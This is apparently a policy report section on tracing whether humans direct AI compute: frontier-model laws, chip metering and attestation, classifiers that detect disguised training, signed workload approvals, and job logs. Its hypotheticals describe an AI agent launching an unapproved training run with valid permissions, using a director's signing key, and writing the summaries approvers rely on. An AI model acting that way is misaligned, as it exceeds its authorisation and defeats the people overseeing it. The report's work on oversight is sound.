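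All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or "initiated the training" of one. New York and Illinois define "person" to include companies and other groups, so the legal initiator is almost always the company rather than the individual who started the run.

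Most duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Revenue is an imprecise measure of who can train a large model. A start-up could pay for a $190 million run with investors' money while earning very little, and would then have only the lighter duties, such as publishing a basic report when it releases a model and reporting serious incidents.

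A large developer must publish a safety framework and, when it releases a model, a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. The laws differ mainly in these respects:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
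|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Statement of owners and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

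Each New York or Illinois statement must name three contacts who can answer the state's questions. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, while a publicly traded developer must list only those who own 50% or more. It is unclear whether the 50% rule would cover the Anthropic co-founders' company, which has a majority of votes on general matters but no economic rights. The owners and contacts named may know nothing about a given training run.

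Illinois also requires an outside auditor to assess a developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out its duties. The lead auditor signs the report. Auditors who interpret "empowered" broadly could check whether those staff had ever changed or stopped anything, which would be more informative than a list of their titles. But auditors are checking compliance with the law's safety requirements, and the law does not require anyone's approval before training.

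The frameworks must describe how the company reviews risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. So the state laws focus on what happens to a model once it exists. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that AI companies use strong models internally before releasing them, so rules triggered by public release do not address the risks of automated research. This criticism applies more to the transparency reports than to the quarterly summaries of internal use. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that a model kept in-house is not automatically exempt in Europe either. The Commission's FAQ extends the Act to models used in internal processes essential to providing a product or service to others. It is debatable whether a model that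 only runs research experiments meets that test.

The state laws do not require developers to publish how many operations a training run took, so readers who want to know which models California's law covers depend on outside figures. In *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, for example, Shen and Lim use Epoch AI's data to plot training compute for models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 alongside California's threshold.

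### Federal policy after the rescission

The federal government has not replaced the reporting duty, but Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June, sets up a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. The definition does not depend on compute. A developer may ask whether a model under development qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the scheme as a basis for compulsory licences or advance approval.

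The scheme would therefore create some records about participating companies' most capable models but does not call for information about how a training run began. Its tests also require a model to examine, whereas a developer can tell from a design whether a run will cross a compute threshold.

Federal law could still override the state laws. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), issued in December 2025, aimed to create a single national policy, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. New York amended its law and Illinois passed its own after that order. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, a law firm's overview of the Illinois act, reports that there is still no federal action on AI regulation. California's act does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three states let a developer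 meet its incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal rule, once the state has designated one.

### A run that nobody approved

Suppose an AI agent at a large American developer uses a service account with valid permissions to start a training run on the 100,000 chips in the earlier example. Nobody has approved the run, and a manager discovers it after a week, by which time it has used about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

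If she stops the run and deletes the model, the company will probably file nothing about it. The total has passed the EU's threshold, but the EU's duties apply to providers that place a model on its market, and this model will never reach that market. The total is below the state laws' threshold of 10^26, and those laws do not require a notice for each run anyway.

The state laws require reports of critical safety incidents. These include a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. An agent that openly used the permissions it had would meet neither definition. The episode might appear in the next quarterly summary of internal use, but only if the company had assessed it as part of a catastrophic risk. The summary would be confidential and exempt from state public-records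 laws.

If the manager instead lets the run finish and the company releases the model, the company will notify the Commission and publish its transparency reports. These filings could be identical to those for a run that a research director had planned for six months. Under the state laws, an incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. This is the closest those laws come to requiring a record of AI's role, but the company files the report only after something has gone badly wrong.

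### How much compute the rules miss

Thresholds on training runs also leave out most of what large fleets do. Final training runs take only about a twentieth of OpenAI's compute, based on estimates from Epoch AI and from Denain and Wu.

To see what that means in operations, take a developer with a million H100-equivalents, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind. An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the fleet would perform 10^26 operations every 2.9 days, or enough in a year for 126 runs at the American line. With OpenAI's proportions, the compute would divide roughly as follows:

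| Use | Share of compute | Equivalent number of 10^26 runs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 50% | 63 |
| Experiments and other research | 45% | 57 |
| Final training runs | 5% | 6 |

If final runs took as large a share of research spending as at MiniMax, they would account for 14 of the 126. These figures are rough because the calculation uses shares of spending as shares of operations, combines estimates from different years and applies the same utilisation to every use. Some of the research in the middle row could also exceed the threshold, because it includes large models that companies trained but never released.

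Much of the rest consists of jobs far below any threshold. An experiment that uses 1,000 of these chips for a week takes about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so a company could run 400 of them without reaching 10^26 FLOP in total. Experiments are also the work that AI agents are best placed to propose and start on their own, since each one is small enough that a busy manager may not look at it.

Training thresholds do not cover inference, the computation that runs the agents. Doubling the number of agents working on its research would not by itself put a developer over any of these thresholds. The summaries of internal use under the state laws might mention the change, but only when discussing risk, and they would not report how much compute the agents used.

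The cluster reports in the 2023 order would have covered more than the reports on individual runs. They would have given the government each large cluster's total capacity, including capacity used for experiments and inference, but not how the company divided it among those uses. Neither the EU Act nor the three state laws require equivalent reports.

### Thresholds as a first filter

A compute threshold can identify the few companies worth questioning with little reporting work. BIS estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms, exceeded its thresholds, and that the new reports would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about 333 hours each, a small burden for a firm that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run. California's criteria for revising the definitions in its law include whether developers can tell in advance if they will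 be covered, whether the definitions are simple, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A FLOP count does well on the first two and badly on the third, because only the developer has the full figures unless someone measures its compute independently.

The usual objection to a fixed threshold is that it goes out of date, and it does, because spending on training rises and more models cross it. BIS wrote in 2024 that virtually no model in use exceeded 10^26. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments. If the threshold does not change, officials will receive more notices about models that are no longer exceptional.

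Better algorithms have the opposite effect because they let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026 and fall below the American threshold. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of notices but let more of these models go unreported. The EU can respond by changing its threshold or by designating individual models below it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

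Developers could also stay below the line by splitting up their training. BIS's draft applied to "any AI model training run" above the line, so a developer could argue that two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each were separate runs. The state laws close most of that gap by adding later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total, and the EU counts cumulative compute. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to deal with because the smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's ability while its own training stays well below the line.

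These objections are strong against a threshold meant to measure danger, but they matter less if the threshold is meant to select companies for closer questioning. A company that trains models at 10^26 FLOP is still worth questioning even if some of its important work falls below that line. To learn about human direction, a regulator would then need to ask about all of the company's compute use, including who can start experiments, how much compute they can use without approval, and how often agents start experiments. BIS's draft allowed for such questions in its follow-up to each quarterly notice.

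## What can compute accounting and chip attestation prove?

A count of operations is weak evidence if only the developer can produce it. Compute accounting means measuring how much compute a company uses, and for what, in a way that outsiders can verify. In attestation, a chip produces a cryptographically signed record of its identity and the software it is running. Together, these techniques could show what ran and how large the workload was, but not whether a person chose to run it. Adding a person's signature to the workload would come closer to showing that.

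### Metering without reading the customer's data

Cloud providers measure their customers' use of chips so that they can send bills and keep the machines working. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, describe what providers can learn this way without opening a customer's files:

| Measurement | Do providers collect it? | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Compute available to the customer |
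| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Compute used, kind of workload |
| Activity of each chip's processor and memory | Some do | The same, more precisely |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Exactly what ran |

Customers can hardly falsify the billing data. They could alter the power and traffic patterns, but probably only by slowing down their own workloads.

A provider can calculate an upper limit on the operations a customer performed by multiplying chip-hours by the chip's peak speed. As Egan and Heim note, the provider already has these figures, so the calculation doesn't further reduce the customer's privacy. A customer who rents 5,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, cannot perform more than 3.9 × 10^25 operations. Even if less precise arithmetic doubled the chips' speed, the total would stay below 10^26, so the bill alone is enough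 to rule out a run of 10^26 operations on those chips. For a customer who rents 50,000 chips for the same period, the limit is 3.9 × 10^26. That is enough for a large training run, but the customer could equally have run hundreds of experiments, served a chatbot or left the chips idle.

A provider that knows how busy each processor was can estimate the work done more closely than by assuming peak speed. Power draw is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to useful computation. Heim and colleagues regard even these estimates as upper limits, since some of the operations may have been unrelated to the workload.

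A customer could stay below the reporting threshold at each provider by training one model in stages across several providers. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total, so that they can identify a customer whose cluster is fast enough for a reportable run before the total reaches the threshold. Someone would still have to combine the providers' records to see the whole run.

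### Telling training from inference

Legal thresholds apply to training, so a regulator also needs to know which operations trained a model. One clue is that training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. According to Heim and colleagues, a large training run is also recognisable because it keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, the chips exchange data in regular patterns, and little traffic leaves the data centre.

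Classifiers, programs that learn to sort workloads from such signals, had reached 95% accuracy in earlier studies. Heim and colleagues doubted that this would hold in a working data centre, because the earlier researchers had mostly run the test workloads themselves, with fairly standard software on a few types of machine. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

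Newer results are better. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second from nine sensors built into Nvidia chips, including those for power, temperature and memory use. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to the latest data-centre ones. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at telling whether a chip was training a model, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work. Reading the sensors did not measurably slow the chips, whereas a more detailed profiling tool used by other researchers added at least 1,200% to running time. This largely answers the objection that monitoring slows chips too much, at least for the measurement itself.

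Even with a false-alarm rate of 3%, most flags can be wrong if few customers make false declarations. If a provider checks 10,000 jobs that customers have declared as something other than training, and 100 of these declarations are false, the classifier would flag 99 of the 100, along with about 303 honest jobs. Three out of four flags would then be wrong. The provider can require more confidence before flagging a job, but it will then miss more training. Heim and colleagues suggest checking only the few customers with enough chips for a very large run, and asking those customers about doubtful cases before telling a regulator.

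Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on 20 families of methods for disguising training as other work, without having shown it examples from the family being tested. It was right 95.2% of the time on average, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when the evader had studied the internal workings of an earlier version. Disguised training spread over several chips was easier to catch, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it. That is encouraging because every large run uses many chips. But the largest machine in the tests had eight chips, and a run on 50,000 may allow ways of hiding training that are not possible in a small test.

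These results depend on genuine sensor readings. A cloud customer usually cannot tamper with them, but the owner of the machines controls the software that reads the sensors and could report false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a measurement that the owner does not control, using a probe attached to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings of the power signal alone, a classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The researchers also disguised training in four new ways, and the classifier detected at least 99% of it for three of them. For the fourth, it detected between 48% and 88%, or at least 98% once they added a rule designed for that case.

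The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. If the same penalties applied to the $190 million run described earlier, hiding it would raise its cost to between $264 million and $619 million. A government might pay that, but the added cost would strongly deter a company with competitors.

To use an outside probe, inspectors would need physical access to the machines and would probably have to stay on site. Gargiulo and Kulp also point out that attackers have used physical signals of this kind to recover the design and parameters of models, so a developer has reason to worry about who holds the recordings. Sensors that report once a second record far less detail and are easier to defend against objections about trade secrecy.

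The distinction between training and inference may become less useful, since reinforcement learning already combines the two. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that they may come to look alike, and that models can gain ability from more inference without further training. Even if a classifier labeled every workload correctly, the rules might then not cover some of them.

### When the developer owns the chips

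A company that runs its own data centres has no cloud provider to meter it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for this situation, intended to work between rival governments as well as between a regulator and a company. It has three parts:

- Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, occasionally saves a snapshot of the model parameters in the chip's memory. The chip attests that it is running this firmware.
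- The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors check that repeating the training from the transcript would have produced the snapshots, using a method that keeps the contents confidential.
- Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a forbidden run used a fraction f of a company's chips, and inspectors chose n chips at random, then

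chance of missing the run = (1 − f)^n

If a run uses 10,000 of 100,000 chips, inspectors who sample 50 chips would miss it about once in 200 attempts. If it uses only 1,000, they would miss it 60% of the time, and they would need to sample about 300 chips to cut that to 5%. The method suits the largest runs, and it works only if the list of chips is complete. Shavit acknowledges that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features, and presents the design as a set of open problems.

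The transcript would be an unusually full record of a training run. An inspector could use it to learn how much of the training was reinforcement learning, or whether the data included code for cyberattacks. But it would not name the people or software that made these choices.

Later proposals build on this design. Rahman and Tajdari's survey of them includes a proposed treaty that would restrict large training runs but allow inference, and a 2025 scheme for verifying international agreements with six layers, one of which is monitoring built into the chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose combining chip registries and reviews of compute logs with hardware that enforces a limit on operations, but accept that the hardware is not ready. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, explores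 how to judge a chip's activity from its response times when neither the chip nor the computer around it is trustworthy. The paper's motivation is that current chips provide little telemetry that an outsider can trust.

### Caps that depend on purpose

Some proposals would require records of what a workload is for, as well as what kind of computation it is. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. About a week later, AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper suggested several ways to do this within the United States. Under one, each company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for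 safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research, which aims to make models more able.

The accounting would have to be precise. In a fleet of a million H100-equivalents, the permitted 5% is 50,000 chips. Misclassifying 3% of the fleet's compute would be an error of 30,000 chips, more than half the permitted amount.

No sensor can detect what a workload is for, because the same inference program on the same chips can answer a paying customer, write training data for the next model, or run an AI agent that designs experiments. AI Futures Project expects that companies might ask an outside firm to generate training data and send it back, so that the work counts as customer service. It proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

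Separating safety research from capabilities research is harder still, because much research is both. AI Futures Project would avoid the question by making companies publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost of work that its competitors could also use. Publication also exposes trade secrets, so the proposal allows exceptions, such as for code that would reveal a model's design. It would start with a small share, such as 5%, and raise it if the rules worked.

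Auditors with the same access as employees would check the figures. They could ask who chose a workload as well as what it was for, but the proposal does not include this.

### How a chip attests to its software

Attestation can identify the exact program that ran, which a classifier cannot. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same one. The usual procedure runs as follows:

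1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it, and stores the hashes where later software cannot change them. Engineers call this measurement.
3. The verifier, the person or organisation checking the machine, sends it a random number.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes and the random number. Because the number is new each time, the operator cannot reuse an old report.
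5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with a list of known values.

The list of known hashes largely determines what an attestation report proves. A verifier can recognise a manufacturer's firmware because the manufacturer publishes its hashes, but nobody publishes the hash of a secret training program. Unless someone trustworthy has read that program's code and recorded its hash, the verifier learns only that the same unknown program ran twice. To protect trade secrets, an auditor could inspect the code once under a confidentiality agreement, and a regulator could then look for its hash in later reports without seeing the code.

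Nvidia's H100 and many data-centre processors from Intel and AMD include a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operator cannot normally read or alter. Heim and colleagues reported in 2024 that cloud providers were increasingly offering these environments, but that nobody had fully tested them for checking AI workloads in practice. An H100's attestation report covers the chip's own firmware and settings. The customer's program starts on the computer's main processor, so that processor has to attest to the program.

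The sensor readings that classifiers use have no such protection yet. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a dependable monitor would need sensors the operator cannot tamper with, readings signed by the hardware, and attestation of the monitoring software.

Researchers have found weaknesses in several manufacturers' secure hardware, so a signed report is less convincing when the operator has physical control of the machine. AI Futures Project thinks American companies are unlikely to tamper with chips in their own data centres, and considers software-based attestation a useful addition to auditors. It expects much more determined cheating between governments, and wants more secure hardware before relying on attestation there.

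If everything works, attestation shows that a given program ran on a given chip at about a given time. It does not show who wanted the program to run or whether the person who approved it understood it. If a research director and an AI agent each started the same program on the same chip, the two attestation reports would contain identical hashes. A report also omits any data or instructions that the program fetches after it starts, unless the program records hashes of those too.

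A report about one workload also doesn't rule out another one elsewhere. To prove that a forbidden run did not happen, a verifier has to account for all the chips and all their time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes secure hardware, still in early design, that would do this through compute accounting. If approved workloads account for everything a chip did, there is no capacity left for a hidden one.

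### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The debate over attestation in Washington is mostly about where chips are. Smugglers move advanced chips to China despite US export controls, and *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing those controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

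One way to limit where a chip could be is to time its reply to a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the same secret key it uses for other attestation and sends it back. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light can travel only 3,000 kilometres in that time, there and back. Signals in optical fibre are slower, so the true distance is probably below 1,000 kilometres. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

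The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a check of this kind. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment for covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must help to establish whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic audit. Rehman objects that owners could move chips to prepare for regularly scheduled inspections, and argues that inspectors should arrive at random, as Shavit's sampling would also require.

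The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

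Nvidia's own products are better evidence of what is feasible. In December 2025 it announced software that tracks the location of its data-centre chips. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* reported Nvidia's assurance that the software contained no "kill switch" for disabling chips remotely. The service, called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 at no charge. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes it as a tool for monitoring chips' health and validating their integrity. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had decided to require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use the service to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS.

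Congress had not enacted the bill by early December 2026. Senators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill, and on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip measures for inclusion (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

Foreign customers may dislike equipment that reports to an American company and, through audits, to the American government. Reports of a chip's location and identity reveal little about a customer's work, but continuous readings of its activity are more intrusive. Shavit would limit monitoring to specialised data-centre chips and rejects hardware surveillance of personal computers on ethical grounds. Limiting the reports to location protects privacy but makes them nearly useless as evidence of human direction, because a chip can be in the location its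 export licence requires and still run any workload for anyone.

### Signing the workload

Attestation could carry evidence of a human decision if the decision had a signature of its own. Before a run, the person approving it would use a private key to produce

authorisation = signature over (hash of the workload, compute budget, expiry date)

The hash would cover the code, the settings, the list of training data and any starting parameters. The scheduler, or in a stricter version the chip, would block software whose hash did not match a signed one. A meter would count chip-hours and stop the job when the budget ran out.

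For a run of 10^26 operations, which needs about 69 million chip-hours at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, a research director might sign a budget of 75 million chip-hours to allow for work repeated after failures. Every restart would then trace back to her signature, even if the log showed many start events from a service account. If an engineer doubled the size of the model, the hash would no longer match. The AI agent that used its valid permissions to start a run nobody had approved would have had no signature to present.

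An outsider could check this without seeing the code. The director's public key, the attestation report and the meter's total would show that her key was used to authorise this program, up to this amount of compute. The company would also need a timestamp from an independent service to show that she signed before the run.

The signature would prove that a person or a program had used the director's key. If she keeps the key on her laptop, an agent with access to the laptop may be able to use the key. Keeping it on a separate device that requires a touch for each signature makes this much harder for an agent, though her assistant could touch the device for her.

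She also cannot read a hash, so she relies on what her screen displays, probably a summary, which the agent that proposed the run may have written. The signed statement could include a hash of the summary as well. If the run later caused harm, an investigator could then establish which summary accompanied the approval and whether it was accurate. The investigator still could not tell whether she had read it, because her signature would be just as valid if she had not.

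Her signature also would not show who initiated the run. If the proposer signed too, and each agent had its own key, the record would distinguish an agent's proposal from an employee's. But an employee could dictate a detailed plan for an agent to submit, or submit an agent's idea under his own name.

Engineers correct faults during long runs, and each correction changes the hash. The director could sign every correction, but this would soon become routine. Or she could sign a rule that lets engineers make certain changes without her, but then her signature would no longer identify exactly what ran.

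The gap is widest when the signed program itself chooses what to compute. If the program is an AI agent that is allowed to launch experiments, the hash identifies the agent's software but not the experiments. With a budget of 10^26 operations, the agent could run about 400 experiments, each using 1,000 chips for a week, under a single genuine approval.

A company could instead require a signature for each experiment. A developer that used 450,000 chips for experiments of this size would start 450 a week, or 90 every working day. If 30 research leads shared the approvals, each would sign three a day and have time to read them. If the experiments used 100 chips each, each lead would have 30 a day to sign.

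## Can job logs show whether a person or software started the work?

Signed authorisations for workloads are still a proposal, so finding out who started a job currently means reading logs. A scheduler's log covers the jobs on a cluster, and a cloud provider's audit log covers requests to the provider, such as a request to switch on a thousand machines. Both include a login name in nearly every entry, but the login's owner may have typed the command herself or been asleep while an AI agent used her login.

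### What a scheduler stores

Slurm is a free scheduler that runs on many research clusters. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual for the command that prints Slurm's job records, lists more than a hundred fields. The ones that bear on who started a job are:

- the user who ran it, and the account it ran under, which is often a project's budget;
- the times at which it was submitted, started and ended;
- the resources it asked for and the resources it got;
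- the full command that submitted it, and the directory it worked in;
- the number of times it has restarted.

The job record has no field for an approver or for a parent job (the job that started this one). A program running on the cluster can submit further jobs, and their records look as though the user submitted them herself. The submission command sometimes shows that a program was responsible, for instance by naming a script that belongs to an agent. Slurm can also keep the job's script and environment settings, but only if an administrator has turned this on.

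One field records what started the job, but only in the sense of which part of Slurm found room for it on the cluster.

### What a cloud audit log adds

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, keeps an audit log called CloudTrail. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, each record lists the service that received the request, the action requested and the region. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* describes the details each record includes about the identity behind the request.

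If an employee makes a request with her own credentials, the record gives her user name. Much cloud work instead goes through a role, a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited time. The record then gives the role and the session. It can also show whether the user logged in with a second device, which suggests that a person was present at some point, though not necessarily when the request was sent.

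CloudTrail distinguishes several kinds of software from people. If an AWS service makes the request, as when the autoscaling service adds machines to meet rising demand, the record includes the service's name. Another field identifies the employee for whom a program acted, if they signed in through AWS's central login system. A third identifies an outside company using access that a customer has granted it. In AWS's example of this last case, the role is called Alice but the request came from the outside company's account, so someone who read only the role name would misidentify who was responsible.

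None of the identity types that AWS lists is an AI agent. To CloudTrail, an agent is whatever login or role it uses.

An administrator can require people to state who they are when they take on a role. CloudTrail then records this "source identity" with their later requests, even if they use that role to take on another. This is the closest either log comes to recording the original requester. But AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* warns that AWS does not control the value, so the customer has to stop users from entering whatever they like. CloudTrail also does not record the source identity when an AWS service carries out the action.

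A company that runs Slurm on machines rented from AWS needs both the CloudTrail and Slurm logs. CloudTrail would show who switched the machines on, perhaps months ago, and Slurm would show which login submitted each job since then. AWS writes CloudTrail's records, but the customer decides which people and programs share a login.

### Five things behind one name

The same entry in Slurm's log can have quite different origins:

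| What started the job | Name in the record | Possible clue |
|---|---|---|
| A person typing a command | Hers | Irregular hours, small numbers of jobs |
| A script that runs on a schedule | Whoever set it up, possibly years ago | The same time every night |
| An automatic restart | The original user's | The restart count |
| A program with a service account | The service account's | The name itself, if the company chose it sensibly |
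| An AI agent with a person's credentials | Hers | Dozens of jobs within seconds, or jobs while she is on holiday |

Only the restart count is dependable. The other clues come from patterns of behaviour that people can also produce, since they have long written scripts that submit hundreds of jobs in a loop. A burst of 50 jobs at 3 a.m. might come from an agent or from a script that a researcher finished late that night. A service account doesn't rule out a person either, since someone may have pressed a button on a web page that then submitted the job under that account.

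Agents often use borrowed logins. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. An API key is a secret string that gives access to any program that presents it. If ten agents and three employees share one key, the log cannot distinguish the employees from the agents, or one agent from another. The survey covers organisations in general, and the leading AI developers may be more careful.

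### Jobs that start other jobs

Google's scheduler, Borg, records parent jobs. Google has published Borg's records for May 2019, which cover eight clusters with 96,400 machines in total. Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020) analysed these records in *Borg* and compared them with a set from 2011.

When a parent job ends, Borg also ends its child jobs. A typical parent is a controller that launches many workers to process a large set of data. The analysis found that 87% of jobs with a parent had a kill event, meaning that someone or something cancelled them, compared with 41% of jobs without one. Researchers who had used the 2011 records, which omitted parents, had been puzzled by how many jobs seemed to fail.

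When a cancelled job has a parent, it is more likely that Borg stopped it automatically after the parent finished than that a person was monitoring it and decided to stop it. For cancellations that users did request, the records don't include reasons.

Borg's "user" field has the same ambiguity described above, since it may name an individual developer or a group. Even the resources requested for a job may not reflect a person's choice, because a system called Autopilot sets the request for some jobs from earlier runs and adjusts the limits while the job runs.

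Many task starts in Borg are restarts. A Borg job consists of one or more tasks, each running on one machine. In 2011, the scheduler placed about 0.66 previously running tasks for each new one, based on median hourly rates. By 2019 the ratio was 2.26, so roughly two out of three placements were restarts. Counting starts is therefore as misleading here as in the log of a long training run.

New jobs arrived at an average of 3,360 an hour in each cluster, too many for any team of people to examine. But the largest 1% of jobs used 99.2% of the processing time, and the largest 0.1% used 93.1%. Records of who decided to run the largest 1% would therefore cover almost all the computing.

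Google's clusters in 2019 ran search, video and much else, so the proportions may be different on a cluster for AI research, where a few hundred experiments of similar size can use a lot of compute in total. Even so, a measure of human direction should probably weight each job by the compute it used. Otherwise, thousands of tiny jobs will outweigh the few expensive ones.

### Five hundred entries and one instruction

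Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent to find out why a model does badly on long documents. The agent splits the task among eight subagents, and each submits 50 jobs using the researcher's login. Machine failures cause 100 of the jobs to restart once. The job log then contains 8 × 50 + 100 = 500 entries.

Slurm's command for viewing job records shows only the latest record for each job unless the reader asks for duplicates, so the default view has 400 rows and the full view has 500. A restart also resets the submission time, and the original time appears only in the full view.

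All 500 entries carry the researcher's name, so a count based on names would show that a person started 100% of the work. The figure would be 0% if only jobs submitted by hand were counted, because she submitted none that way. A third measure is the number of human instructions, which is one for all 500 entries. All these figures are accurate, so a company that publishes the share of work started by people or by agents has to choose between them.

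The researcher might have attached a table of 400 settings to her instruction, in which case she determined every job and the agent only submitted them. Or she might have written a single sentence and left the agent and its subagents to choose all 400 experiments. The scheduler's log would be identical in both cases, and the chips' attestation reports might be too.

How much of the compute the researcher directed also depends on the size of the jobs. Suppose 390 of them use 8 chips for an hour each, and the other ten use 800 chips for a day each. The small jobs take 3,120 chip-hours and the large ones 192,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole project costs about $390,000, excluding restarts, and the ten large jobs account for 98% of that. If the agent showed the researcher those ten before submitting them, and she dropped two and changed another, she directed most of the spending in a few minutes.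 If it did not, she may not know what she spent until she gets the monthly bill.

The conversation between the researcher and the agent distinguishes these cases, but Slurm does not store it. Linking the conversation to the job records would be fairly easy. The company could number each request and have the scheduler copy that number into the record of every job that follows from it. Slurm already has a suitable field, a system comment that plug-in software usually sets and only a Slurm administrator can change. The ordinary comment field is less suitable because it is designed to be edited later. An auditor could then group the 500 entries under one request and read what the researcher had asked for, as long as the subagents passed the number on and the company had kept the conversation.

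### Giving agents their own identities

The simplest remedy for borrowed logins is to give each agent its own login. Otsuka and colleagues describe one well-developed method, a framework called SPIFFE, which gives each running program a short-lived certificate. SPIFFE first checks facts about the program, such as which software image it came from and which account it runs under, so another program on the same machine can't simply request the agent's certificate. The payments company Block uses SPIFFE in production, together with related standards.

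If the subagents had separate identities, the log in the example would list 50 jobs under each of the eight, showing that software submitted them. But the log would no longer include the researcher's name, which was its only record of who wanted the work done. Anyone trying to find her would have to look up who owned the subagents, and a subagent that existed for twenty minutes might not be in any register.

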